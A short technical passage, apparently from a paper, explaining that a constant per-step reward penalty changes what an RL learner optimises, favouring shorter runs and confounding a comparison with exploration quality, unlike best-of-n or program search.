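But the shift also changes what the learner is optimising. Subtracting 3 from the reward at every step lowers the total reward by 300 for a run of 100 steps and by 1,200 for a run of 400. This favours larger populations, which finish in fewer steps, even for a learner that explores perfectly. The comparison between rewards can't separate this effect from better exploration. Adding a constant to every score would not change the results of best-of-n or Koenig and colleagues' program search, because both depend only on differences between scores.
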